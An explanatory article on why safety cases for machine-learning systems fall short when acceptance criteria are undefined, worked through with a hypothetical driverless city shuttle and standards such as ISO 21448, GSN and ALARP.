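# Gaps in AI safety cases where safety targets are undefined and good practice is immature

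## Safety cases, safety targets and residual risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer usually writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor reads it before deciding whether the system may operate. The defence, aerospace and rail industries have long used safety cases. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS safety-management manual, requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for one application in one environment. A safety case for a train on one line therefore does not show that the same train is safe on another.

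Safety cases came later to road vehicles. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft required manufacturers to submit claims, arguments and evidence showing that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk (summarised by Connected Automated Driving in *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Much of what manufacturers had to show therefore depended on how "unreasonable" was interpreted.

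### Harm, hazard and risk

Engineers use "safe" in a weaker sense than everyday speech, where it suggests that nothing bad can happen. Much of their vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft standards. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something sets it off, and how likely they are to get out of the way. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place.

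ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. A safe system therefore still carries some residual risk. It can also stop being safe without changing, if public values shift or better technology makes its level of risk unacceptable. ISO/IEC are wary of the word "safety" and advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

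An accident requires both a hazard and surroundings that allow it to cause harm. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, failed to slow down in time and hit an earth embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Kelly, in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, identifies the hazard as an airframe travelling down the runway at about 170 knots without braking. The other factors were in the surroundings: standing water, a crosswind that had become a tailwind, controllers who had not told the pilots about the change, and the embankment. Designers can work on the hazard directly, but they have little power over the surroundings except by restricting where and when the system may run.

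### A shuttle without a driver

As a running example, suppose a city wants to run a small automated shuttle on a fixed loop through its centre. It carries eight passengers and no driver, and it never exceeds 30 km/h. Cameras feed a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled street images. A brake controller, written as conventional software, uses the detector's output to decide when to stop. One hazard is that the shuttle keeps moving towards a person in its path. Another is that it brakes hard for no reason and throws a standing passenger to the floor.

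The city would restrict where the shuttle could go. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) uses the term operational design domain for the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function. For the shuttle, these might be the loop, daylight, dry weather or light rain, and the speed limit of 30 km/h. The conditions also include the state of the vehicle, such as its computing capacity and how well its sensors detect its surroundings. The safety case covers only this domain.

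### How a safety case fits together

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, and a reader can easily lose track of which evidence supports which claim. Researchers at the University of York devised the Goal Structuring Notation in the early 1990s to show these links. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) now defines the notation, which has six main elements.

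| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "The shuttle is acceptably safe on the city loop" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a claim to its sub-claims | "Argument over each identified hazard" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | "Brake test report" |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A definition or a limit of scope | "Operational design domain of the shuttle" |
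| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without proof | "The hazard list is complete" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | "The transport authority accepts arguments by hazard" |

In a small diagram for the shuttle, the top rectangle holds the overall claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe on the city loop. Lines with hollow arrowheads connect it to two context boxes at its side, one describing the operational design domain and one defining "acceptably safe". A line with a solid arrowhead, which means "supported by", leads down to the strategy of arguing over each hazard. The assumption that the hazard list is complete sits beside that strategy. Below the strategy, one rectangle holds the claim that the risk of striking a pedestrian is tolerable, and another holds the claim that the risk from sudden braking is tolerable.

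The pedestrian claim depends on two further claims, that the detector finds people in time and that the controller then stops the shuttle. A circle under the claim about the controller cites the brake test report. The claim about the detector has only a small hollow diamond under it, which means that nobody has developed that line of argument. The diamond marks an assurance gap, but many other gaps are unmarked. An assurance gap is a place where a safety argument lacks a definition, evidence or reasoning that its claim needs.

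An engineer who draws arrows from a claim to two sub-claims is asserting that the sub-claims together are enough to establish it. A critic may accept both sub-claims and still dispute that step. Context and assumptions attached to the top claim apply to the whole argument beneath it, so a vague definition of "acceptably safe" affects every box on the page. A justification applies only to the element beside it. SCSC warn that drawing an argument in the notation does nothing to establish its truth. A diagram does, however, give critics something definite to challenge. A specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step is known as a defeater.

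### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

The box that defines "acceptably safe" contains a safety target, which is any statement, in numbers or words, of how safe a system must be. There are two kinds of safety target, and people often confuse them.

An acceptance criterion is the level of risk from the whole system that counts as tolerable. ISO gives the example of one accident per a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The criterion may also be qualitative, such as the rule that risk be as low as reasonably practicable, or it may rest on a comparison. For instance, engineers could allow a lane-keeping system's mistaken pull on the steering to be about as strong as a gust of side wind, since drivers cope with gusts.

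A validation target is a measurable pass mark for a test that engineers derive from an acceptance criterion. An example is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022), an automotive engineering paper, uses the term only for the amount of testing, in hours or representative miles. The broader definition is more useful for machine learning, where a pass mark may have nothing to do with distance driven.

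For the shuttle, an acceptance criterion might cap the rate of serious injuries to pedestrians. A validation target might be the share of pedestrians that the detector must find in a set of recorded street scenes. A city council can debate the injury rate, but to judge the detection rate it needs to know how often missed pedestrians are injured. One validation target is probably not enough, because the injury rate also depends on the brakes and on how people behave around the vehicle. ISO therefore allows several validation targets under a single acceptance criterion.

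European law builds on the same distinction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles. As Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) quote it in *Risk Management Core*, the manufacturer must define the acceptance criteria, from which the validation targets follow, to evaluate the residual risk in the operational design domain. Makers of ordinary cars never had to be so explicit. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, they rate each hazardous event by its severity, by exposure to it and by how well a driver could control it, then apply the measures prescribed for that rating. Salem and colleagues point out that the standard never states how much risk remains after those measures. This worked for driver assistance because a person could overrule the system and that person's ability served as an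 unspoken reference for acceptable risk, but the shuttle has no such person on board.

### Danger without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software bug. Engineers who apply it assume that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. That assumption does not hold for vehicles that have to interpret their surroundings. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers the remaining hazards. Its central idea is that a system can behave dangerously even when every component works.

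ISO illustrates this with a car on a highway whose automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The car brakes sharply in moving traffic, although nothing in it has broken. The circumstance that led to the mistake is called the triggering condition, and the poor recognition it exposed is called a functional insufficiency. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign from those the system must handle, or in performance, such as a sensor's limited range.

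Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, link problems with specifications to the semantic gap, the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what its specification says. They trace the gap partly to the complexity of the system and its environment, and partly to handing decisions from a person to a machine that lacks the person's grasp of context. Human drivers, for example, can recognise a child in a cardboard robot costume as a child without a written rule.

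On a bright winter afternoon, with the sun low over wet paving, a man might step off the kerb in front of the shuttle, pushing a tall rack of clothes. The detector, trained mostly on people with clear outlines, could miss him. The cameras and processor would be working correctly, and the brake controller would be following its specification for an empty road, so the shuttle would drive on. Whether harm followed would depend on whether the man could get clear in time, but the hazard would already exist, and replacing parts would not remove it.

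ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies can be read as design faults, but keeps them separate because the remedies differ. The shuttle's engineers might retrain the detector, add another kind of sensor, or bar the vehicle from running when the sun is low. They can do these things only if somebody has noticed that low sun is a problem. Burton and Herd therefore describe the work as finding as many triggering conditions as possible, so that engineers can make them safe, while keeping the unknown remainder small.

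ISO 21448 does not cover functions such as airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have established and trusted methods. These methods count as good practice, meaning that regulators and the profession accept them as sufficient for a known kind of risk.

### What conventional software has to show

Good practice for ordinary software is spread over many standards with different vocabularies. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), Hawkins, Habli and Kelly identified four principles these standards share, plus one that applies across the other four, and called them the "4+1" principles. They compared the principles with DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508, which applies across industries. Their *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (2013) uses the principles as a basis for safety arguments.

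**Principle 1** is that engineers define safety requirements for the ways software can contribute to system hazards. They usually find these by working back from each hazard to its possible causes. On some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the bloodstream, the software read one keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100. A useful requirement is specific to that failure, because a general requirement for correct software might never lead anyone to test for it. All three standards provide for linking hazards to requirements, although DO-178C does so best when used with a companion standard on aircraft systems.

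**Principle 2** is that engineers must preserve a requirement's intent when they break it down into detail. In the Warsaw case, the intent was lost. The original requirement, that spoilers and reverse thrust deploy only on the ground, was sound because deploying them in the air can be catastrophic. In slightly simplified form, the software let the spoilers deploy if each main landing gear bore more than 12 tons or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust depended on the weight condition alone. The pilots had banked the aircraft against a crosswind that was no longer there, so it landed on one side, and the wheel that touched the runway slid on the water without spinning up. The software followed its specification, and the pilots could not override it.

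Conventional projects guard against this by tracing every detailed requirement to its parent. Hawkins and colleagues consider the practice universal but limited, because a trace records that two requirements are connected but seldom why the detailed one captures the intent. An engineer can at least trace "stop for pedestrians" down to particular lines of code in the shuttle's brake controller. Nobody can do that for the detector, because no one wrote down what a pedestrian looks like. Burton and Herd treat the chosen training and test data as an implicit specification, so a reviewer of the detector has a set of images rather than a list of requirements.

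**Principle 3**, the most familiar, is that the software must satisfy its safety requirements. The standards are strongest here, and engineers combine testing, expert review and, increasingly, mathematical proof. Each method has limits. Tests cover only a fraction of the possible inputs, and a proof is only as good as its model of the world. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because a software error shut down the descent engines too early. Testers had not adequately checked how the software would respond to brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

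Under **Principle 4**, engineers should find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not anticipate. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur produced false indications and dangerous autopilot activity. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a back-up. After a restart, the software no longer treated the failed unit as faulty, and it used that unit's bad data when the back-up also failed. Hawkins and colleagues find the standards weakest on this principle. Developers must show that they have not introduced errors, but none of the three standards explicitly requires them to keep analysing the software design for new hazards as it develops. Conventional software is therefore a demanding but imperfect benchmark for machine learning.

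The extra principle, **4+1**, is that confidence in the other four should match the software's contribution to risk. The standards do this through graded levels of integrity or assurance. IEC 61508 bases its levels on risk reduction, the aviation standard mainly on severity, and ISO 26262 on several factors, including controllability by the driver. Losing the Boeing 777's primary flight computers could mean losing the aircraft, so the developers made them triple-redundant and included mathematical proofs in their evidence. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a separate hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection. The two are sufficiently independent that the engineers could accept less evidence for the software. The shuttle's detector, as described so far, is more like the 777's flight computers, because nothing else on board would detect a pedestrian it missed.

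## Why a safety argument cannot be concluded without a defined target

The top claim in the shuttle's diagram is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on the city loop. Burton and Herd use a stricter definition of a claim, from an ISO standard on assurance. Under that definition, a claim is a true-or-false statement that limits both the values an unambiguously defined property may take and the uncertainty about whether the property stays within those values. "Acceptably safe" doesn't name a property or set any limits, so no amount of evidence about the shuttle can yet show that the claim is true.

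### The claim written out

For a machine-learning component, Burton and Herd supply the missing detail in the form of a contract. A stands for the assumptions about the inputs, which cover both the surroundings and the rest of the vehicle. G stands for the guarantee, a condition that the model's output must satisfy. Ideally, every input that satisfies A would lead to an output that satisfies G. No realistic model achieves this, so the claim asks only that it happen often enough:

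P(G | A) ≥ AC

The left side is the probability that the output satisfies the guarantee, given that the input satisfies the assumptions. AC, short for acceptance criteria, is the lowest tolerable value of that probability (Burton, 2022, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*). For the shuttle's detector, AC is a share of the whole vehicle's tolerable risk, expressed as a success rate. An AC of 0.9999 means the detector may miss at most 1 person in 10,000.

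The probability weights each input by how often it occurs in the operational design domain. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly for a city street, so engineers estimate the failure rate from a sample. Burton and Herd use "assurance gap" only for the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates, which is one case of the wider kind of gap.

A more recent method, *CUBICS* (2026), gives each situation its own contract and combines their guarantees into an overall one. The shuttle might have one contract for overcast weather and another for low sun. The detector's guarantee can also serve as evidence for an assumption in the brake controller's contract. Someone must still decide how high the combined guarantee has to be.

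### A missing or unclear acceptance criterion

Suppose the shuttle's engineers stage 50,000 independent encounters with pedestrians and the detector misses nobody. With 95% confidence, its miss rate is no higher than about 6 in 100,000. If the city's limit is 1 in 10,000, the detector meets it. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the test has not shown that the detector meets it, and the engineers would need roughly 300,000 encounters without a miss. If the city has set no limit, the engineers could lower the upper bound on the miss rate with more testing, but they could not conclude that it was low enough.

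The engineers would also struggle to design the detector. A more sensitive detector misses fewer people but more often reports people who are not there, and each false report may throw a standing passenger to the floor. Burton notes that several safety goals can place conflicting criteria on one model, and treats this as an optimisation problem. Without a limit for each hazard, the engineers themselves have to decide how to balance missed pedestrians against falling passengers, probably without telling anyone.

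Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains that researchers must define in advance the largest shortfall they would accept. A trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Setting the margin early would also help with the shuttle, because a city that chose its limit after seeing the result of 6 in 100,000 could pick one that the detector had already met.

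Some criteria exist on paper but are too vague to apply. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) found that neither UN Regulation No. 157 nor the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles defines safety or risk. Both texts define only "unreasonable" risk, as an increase over a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews an industry white paper with a similar problem. In it, several companies defined safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but their objective seemed to be fewer crashes than an average human driver, and they left the link between the two unclear. A shuttle could crash less often than the average driver and still pose a risk that the public considers unreasonable, for instance if most of its victims were children.

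Nolte and colleagues call "safety" an open signifier, a word with no precise meaning in general language, so people can agree that they want "safe" vehicles without noticing that they mean different things. The everyday sense of no risk at all also has some support in law, since a German legal definition cited in the paper counts even harm that is "theoretically possible, but practically unlikely" as a risk. A council that has approved a "safe" shuttle may believe it has ruled out collisions, while the engineers believe it has accepted a small number.

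Comparisons with human drivers can also be ambiguous. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) lists several ways to make them. A comparison may count only deaths or also injuries, and it may include all drivers or only unimpaired ones. A national death rate includes deaths on fast roads that the shuttle will never use. Even a local rate can mislead if the shuttle protects its passengers well but puts pedestrians at greater risk than a car would.

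Finally, a criterion can be clear but concern something that no available test measures. The city might allow one serious injury to a pedestrian per ten million kilometres. Recorded street scenes contain no injuries, so even a perfect score on a test that uses them cannot show whether the shuttle meets that limit until someone derives a validation target from it. Burton and Herd add that engineers may not be able to observe directly whether the guarantee holds, and may have to infer it from other measurable properties of the model.

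### Incomplete assumptions and guarantees

A precise AC is of little use if the assumptions or the guarantee leave out something important. Suppose low sun accounts for 4% of the shuttle's encounters in service but only 0.1% of the 50,000 tests, and the detector misses one person in 200 in low sun and nobody otherwise. The 50 tests in low sun would probably produce no misses, and the engineers would report an upper bound of 6 in 100,000 on the miss rate. The true rate in service would be 20 in 100,000, twice the limit of 1 in 10,000.

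The engineers could exclude low sun from A. The claim might then be true, but it would not cover a shuttle still running on a bright winter afternoon. Burton points out that engineers must also argue that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation. Assumptions also go out of date. Burton and Herd mention changes in the surroundings, new tasks for the system, and triggering conditions discovered only in the field.

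Burton's example of an incomplete guarantee is "detect a pedestrian in the road". It does not specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the detector must find one, or how many times in a row the detector can miss one before the vehicle does something unsafe. The shuttle can probably tolerate one missed video frame, but at 30 km/h it travels almost 17 metres during a two-second miss.

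A detector can also meet a limit on its average miss rate while missing some people far more often than others. If wheelchair users make up one in 1,000 encounters, a detector that misses one wheelchair user in ten could still meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. Burton therefore suggests that a guarantee could limit successive errors and require errors to be spread evenly across kinds of input. It could also require robustness to small changes in lighting or sensor noise, and confidence scores that match how often the model is right.

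### Inconclusive and refuted arguments

An argument can fail to show that the detector is safe enough without showing that it is unsafe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a more rigorous kind of safety case, distinguishes the two outcomes with terms from philosophy. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence is inadequate, such as too few tests or an evaluation of an earlier version of the system, and it leaves the argument inconclusive. A rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts the claim and, if it stands, refutes it.

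The shuttle's 50,000 encounters could have produced any of these outcomes. The table shows three possible results, with 95% confidence for each bound.

| People missed | Miss rate per 100,000 | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in 100,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about 6 | Met | Inconclusive | No verdict |
| 3 | About 1.6 to 16 | Inconclusive | Refuted | No verdict |
| 12 | About 14 to 39 | Refuted | Refuted | No verdict |

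If the claim is refuted, the engineers have to change the shuttle, restrict its use or accept a weaker claim. If the argument is inconclusive, more tests may be enough. If there is no limit, more tests cannot help, and someone with the authority to set one needs to do so. Axelsson warns that researchers are especially prone to put "spin" on inconclusive results when they compare treatments. A shuttle operator might do the same by announcing that 50,000 encounters without a miss had proved the vehicle safe.

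*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the Assurance 2.0 method to the most advanced general-purpose AI models. If investigators confirm a doubt about a claim, the claim becomes "unsupported" or "false", depending on the type of doubt. If they can neither confirm nor dismiss the doubt, the claim stays unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top of the argument. An undefined target raises this kind of unresolved doubt, because a critic can always object that the risk is too high and the engineers have no limit to cite in reply.

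### The semantic gap

The city council could set a numerical limit by vote, but it could not settle A and G that way, because nobody can list everything the shuttle will meet or everything people expect of it. The resulting difference between what designers intend and what their specification says is called the semantic gap. *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* links this gap to driving tasks that engineers have only partly defined explicitly, which makes it harder to argue that the safety requirements are complete.

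*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) attributes the semantic gap to complex and unpredictable surroundings, an equally complex system, and the transfer of decisions from people to that system. It finds the same causes behind gaps in moral responsibility and legal liability. It summarises the risk from the semantic gap as "Acceptable safety is under-specified".

The paper's first case is automated driving in cities. Streets are crowded with road users of different sizes, speeds and abilities, whose behaviour will change as they get used to automated vehicles. A machine learning network can learn from examples where nobody can write the rules, but its answers can be unstable. In the paper's example, a network gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a human and 67% for a road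 sign. Engineers then have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches an intended behaviour they could not write down, which is no easier than specifying it.

Because no driver can take over, the specification also has to cover situations in which the vehicle cannot reach a completely safe state. Some of these require judgement. For example, a human driver will cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, and a vehicle that never did so might surprise the driver behind and cause a collision.

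The other case is AI Clinician, an experimental system that advises intensive care doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The system uses 48 variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then selects one of five dose levels for each treatment over a four-hour window. Doctors want to cure the patient, but the developers had to express this goal as taking actions that probably lead towards higher-scoring states.

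All three causes are present here too. Doctors disagree about the right balance of fluid and vasopressors, so there is no settled practice to specify. The system ignores the patient's history and uses only what the electronic record contains, so it might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much. The doctor makes the final decision, but a busy doctor may come to accept the advice without question.

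The most direct test would be to follow the system's advice and compare patients' outcomes with those under standard treatment, but this could endanger patients. The developers instead estimated the value of the advice from records of past care, which meant modelling doctors as if they, like the system, ignored the patient's history. A hospital could therefore set a precise limit on deaths and still lack a safe way to measure directly whether the system met it. Sepsis treatment is a much narrower task than city driving, which suggests that restricting a system's task does not by itself solve this problem.

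The main remedy in both cases is still to restrict the system. Carmakers limit vehicles to mapped districts and put safety drivers in test cars, and AI Clinician works with fewer kinds of information than a doctor. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits reduce the benefits. The limits can also create hazards, as when AI Clinician makes its mistake with the fluid-overloaded patient because it lacks information a doctor would have.

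The semantic gap also affects the numerical limit. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that semantic gaps leave acceptance criteria poorly defined. The council may find it easy to vote for a limit of 1 miss in 10,000, but it cannot know what it has accepted until somebody can tell it which people the detector is likely to miss and in which conditions.

### Machine learning and the "4+1" principles

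Conventional software already meets the "4+1" principles imperfectly. Machine learning in open surroundings has difficulty with every one of them.

| Principle | What machine learning makes difficult | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define safety requirements for the software's part in each hazard | Engineers cannot list every relevant condition | Nobody has set a tolerable miss rate or listed all the conditions in which it must hold |
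| 2. Preserve the intent of requirements as they become more detailed | Data replace part of the written specification | Labelled street images stand in for a definition of "pedestrian" |
| 3. Show that the software satisfies its requirements | Test results may not carry over to new inputs | A small change in the light turns a detection into a miss |
| 4. Find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that nobody anticipated | Unknown triggering conditions remain, and new ones appear | Delivery robots arrive on the loop after approval |
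| 4+1. Match confidence to the software's contribution to risk | Neither the required confidence nor a sufficient set of methods is settled | The assessor cannot say how much testing is enough |

These difficulties add to one another. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that gaps in knowledge lead to incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete testing. The shuttle may therefore pass every test its engineers have written, while their argument remains poor under Principle 3 because of what they left out under Principle 1.

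The row on confidence matters most when the target is undefined. For a conventional brake controller, an assessor can look up what the standard demands at a given integrity level. In 2023, Burton and Herd found no industry consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate machine learning in safety-critical uses. Burton and colleagues had earlier written that it is hard even to know what degree of confidence to require. An assessor of the detector may therefore lack both a limit and an accepted procedure to use in its place.

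### Engineers have always worked with imperfect targets

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new. Carmakers have built on ISO 26262 for years, although the standard never states how much risk remains. Burton and colleagues concede that matching a specification to people's intentions is already a general problem with complex systems, which engineers manage through requirements reviews and field trials. Rueß and Burton cite a NASA study which concluded that conventional software for controlling vehicle acceleration was "untestable". And according to *The Safety of Autonomy*, established principles, such as the need to deal with single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems.

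The sceptic is right that a target need not be perfect. If the detector missed one pedestrian in ten, the city could reject it without first agreeing on an exact limit. The city has difficulty deciding when the result meets some reasonable limits but not others, as it did after the 50,000 encounters.

Safety arguments for older systems could use vague targets because they had other support. Rueß and Burton identify four sources: a responsible human to fall back on, deterministic behaviour that engineers can test, well-defined surroundings, and a complete specification before operation. Compliance with an accepted standard could also replace an explicit risk figure. The shuttle has no driver, its surroundings keep changing, and its detector has neither a complete specification nor an accepted standard of proof. *The Safety of Autonomy* acknowledges that engineers must supplement or revise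 existing methods where objectives are partly implicit.

Engineers can fill some of the gaps in the argument. Burton and Herd suggest requiring a system to detect all obstacles, human or not, which removes the need to define a pedestrian. Rueß and Burton describe pairing an AI component with a conventional control channel and a monitor that switches to that channel when the component's proposed action would be unsafe. They consider such measures useful only for a fairly small class of systems, but a slow shuttle on a fixed loop may be one of them. A simple monitor could stop the shuttle for any object within braking distance, and the city could then accept a rougher target for the detector. But the shuttle would also brake for drifting cardboard boxes, and the city would still have to decide how many passenger falls from braking it would tolerate.

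## Principles for setting a tolerable level of risk

The council needs a risk limit it can defend to the people who will share the street with the shuttle. Regulators and engineers have developed several principles for setting one. Some produce a numerical limit and others a judgement, and a vehicle can satisfy one principle while failing another.

| Principle | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
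| GAMAB ("at least as good") | The total risk of the existing system | A ceiling on the new system's total risk |
| Positive risk balance | The rate at which human drivers cause harm | A ceiling on the automated vehicle's rate, often with a safety margin |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | The death rate of the age group least likely to die | A ceiling on one person's yearly risk from one system |
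| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | The yearly risk to the most exposed person, and the cost and benefit of each further measure | A ban, a list of measures to adopt, or acceptance |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | The severity, likelihood and avoidability of one particular danger | A yes-or-no judgement on that danger |

For the shuttle, we assume that human drivers injure a pedestrian once per 5 million km and that 1 in 20 of these injuries is fatal. The shuttle will cover 50,000 km a year. A flower seller with a stall beside the loop crosses it so often that she bears 1% of the total risk to pedestrians.

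### At least as good as the existing system

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good". Engineers pick an existing system that does the same job, measure its total risk and make that the maximum for the new one. Since only the total counts, the new system may be riskier in some respects if it is safer in others. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) consider the principle relevant when one system replaces another and data on the old one are available.

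The shuttle has no automated predecessor, so the city would compare it with human drivers. One injury per 5 million km is a rate of 2 in 10 million per km, which becomes the ceiling. A shuttle at this ceiling would injure one pedestrian per century on average.

Whether a risk seems tolerable can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose five eight-seat shuttles replace one 40-seat bus. If each shuttle is half as dangerous per kilometre as the bus, the five together still injure two and a half times as many people. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* for counting deaths per head of population as well as per mile. He adds that automated cars as safe as human-driven ones would still be more dangerous per passenger-mile than mass transit.

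### Positive risk balance

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German government said that regulators should not license automated driving unless it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the principle of positive risk balance to this rule. The principle resembles GAMAB, but the comparison is always with human drivers.

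To estimate the automated vehicle's side of the balance before it enters service, engineers can add up the risk over all the scenarios it will meet:

risk = sum over scenarios of (exposure × crash probability × severity)

Engineers use recorded traffic to estimate how often each scenario occurs, and simulations to estimate the crash probabilities and likely injuries (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*). They then compare the total risk with that of human drivers.

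How much safer than a human driver the vehicle has to be is a separate decision. Koopman and Widen cite a RAND Corporation report that popularised 10% as a sufficient improvement. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found that a vehicle four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

| Demand on the shuttle | Pedestrian injuries allowed per 100 million km |
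|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers | 20 |
| 10% better | 18 |
| Four to five times better | 4 to 5 |
| Ten times better | 2 |
| A hundred times better | 0.2 |

Suppose the council considers two targets for the whole vehicle. The "at least as good" target allows 2 injuries in 10 million km, and a tenfold improvement allows 2 in 100 million km.

### Which human driver?

Both targets depend on the figure of one injury per 5 million km, which the city could have calculated differently. Suppose this figure is a national average over all drivers and roads. Assume that the rate is three times as high on city-centre streets, which have more pedestrians, and that attentive, sober drivers injure half as many pedestrians per kilometre as the average driver.

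| Baseline | "At least as good", per 100 million km | Ten times better, per 100 million km |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver, national figures | 20 | 2 |
| Attentive driver, national figures | 10 | 1 |
| Average driver, city-centre streets | 60 | 6 |
| Attentive driver, city-centre streets | 30 | 3 |

"Ten times better than a human driver" can therefore mean anything from 1 to 6 injuries per 100 million km. These ratios are invented, but real ones can be just as large. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, a difference as large as the improvement some people would demand of the vehicle.

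City-centre figures are a fairer comparison, but they give a looser limit, which the council would have to explain to residents. The choice between average and attentive drivers is more a matter of policy. The average includes people who drive drunk or too fast, and a city may not want to license a machine that drives no better than that average. European law uses another reference, the competent and careful driver.

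The data are often too poor to support a precise comparison. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, point out that public crash reports on automated vehicles don't include the distance driven, so they can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate. Koopman and Widen suggest that a margin of ten times or more could make the smaller differences between baselines unimportant. But with such a margin, the city might reject a shuttle that is safer than the drivers it replaces.

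A fair baseline also has to account for the vehicle. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which modern safety equipment hides the poor performance of an automated driver. They cite an analysis that found an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with an early driver-assistance feature on than with it off. The same cars were still said to be much safer than the average US car, which had less safety equipment. The shuttle's 30 km/h limit might hide poor driving in the same way. If a human driver in the same slow vehicle would injure fewer people, the automation has made the street more dangerous than it needed to be.

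### Minimum endogenous mortality

Minimum endogenous mortality, a principle from the European railway standard EN 50126, limits the total risk to any one person, which a comparison with drivers does not. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15 in developed countries, which the standard puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system should not add noticeably to that rate. The standard assumes that a person may be exposed to about 20 such systems, so each may add at most one-twentieth of the rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. The limits for injuries are 1 in 10,000 for serious ones and 1 in 1,000 for light ones.

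At the human rate, the shuttle would cause 0.01 injuries and 0.0005 deaths a year. The flower seller bears 1% of that risk, so her yearly chance of being killed is 5 in a million, half the limit. If the city bought nine more shuttles, her risk would rise to 50 in a million, five times the limit, even though the rate per kilometre stayed the same. The tenfold target would bring her risk back to 5 in a million.

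The principle can produce very low target failure rates that are hard to reach with machine learning. The split into 20 equal shares is a convention. A system that brings great benefits gets the same allowance as one that brings few, and the principle doesn't require anyone to consider whether spending a little more money would make either safer.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

Under ALARP, people have to consider that. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, divides risk into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, people may run the risk only if they have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. At the human rate, the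 flower seller's risk of 1 in 200,000 is in this middle region.

When a risk falls in the middle region, engineers first look for established good practice. If it fits the case, HSE considers the decision straightforward. If good practice is missing or out of date, HSE suggests weighing costs against benefits, though never as the only argument. The shuttle's detector falls into this second group, so its engineers have to rely more heavily on the cost-benefit calculation than makers of conventional machines do.

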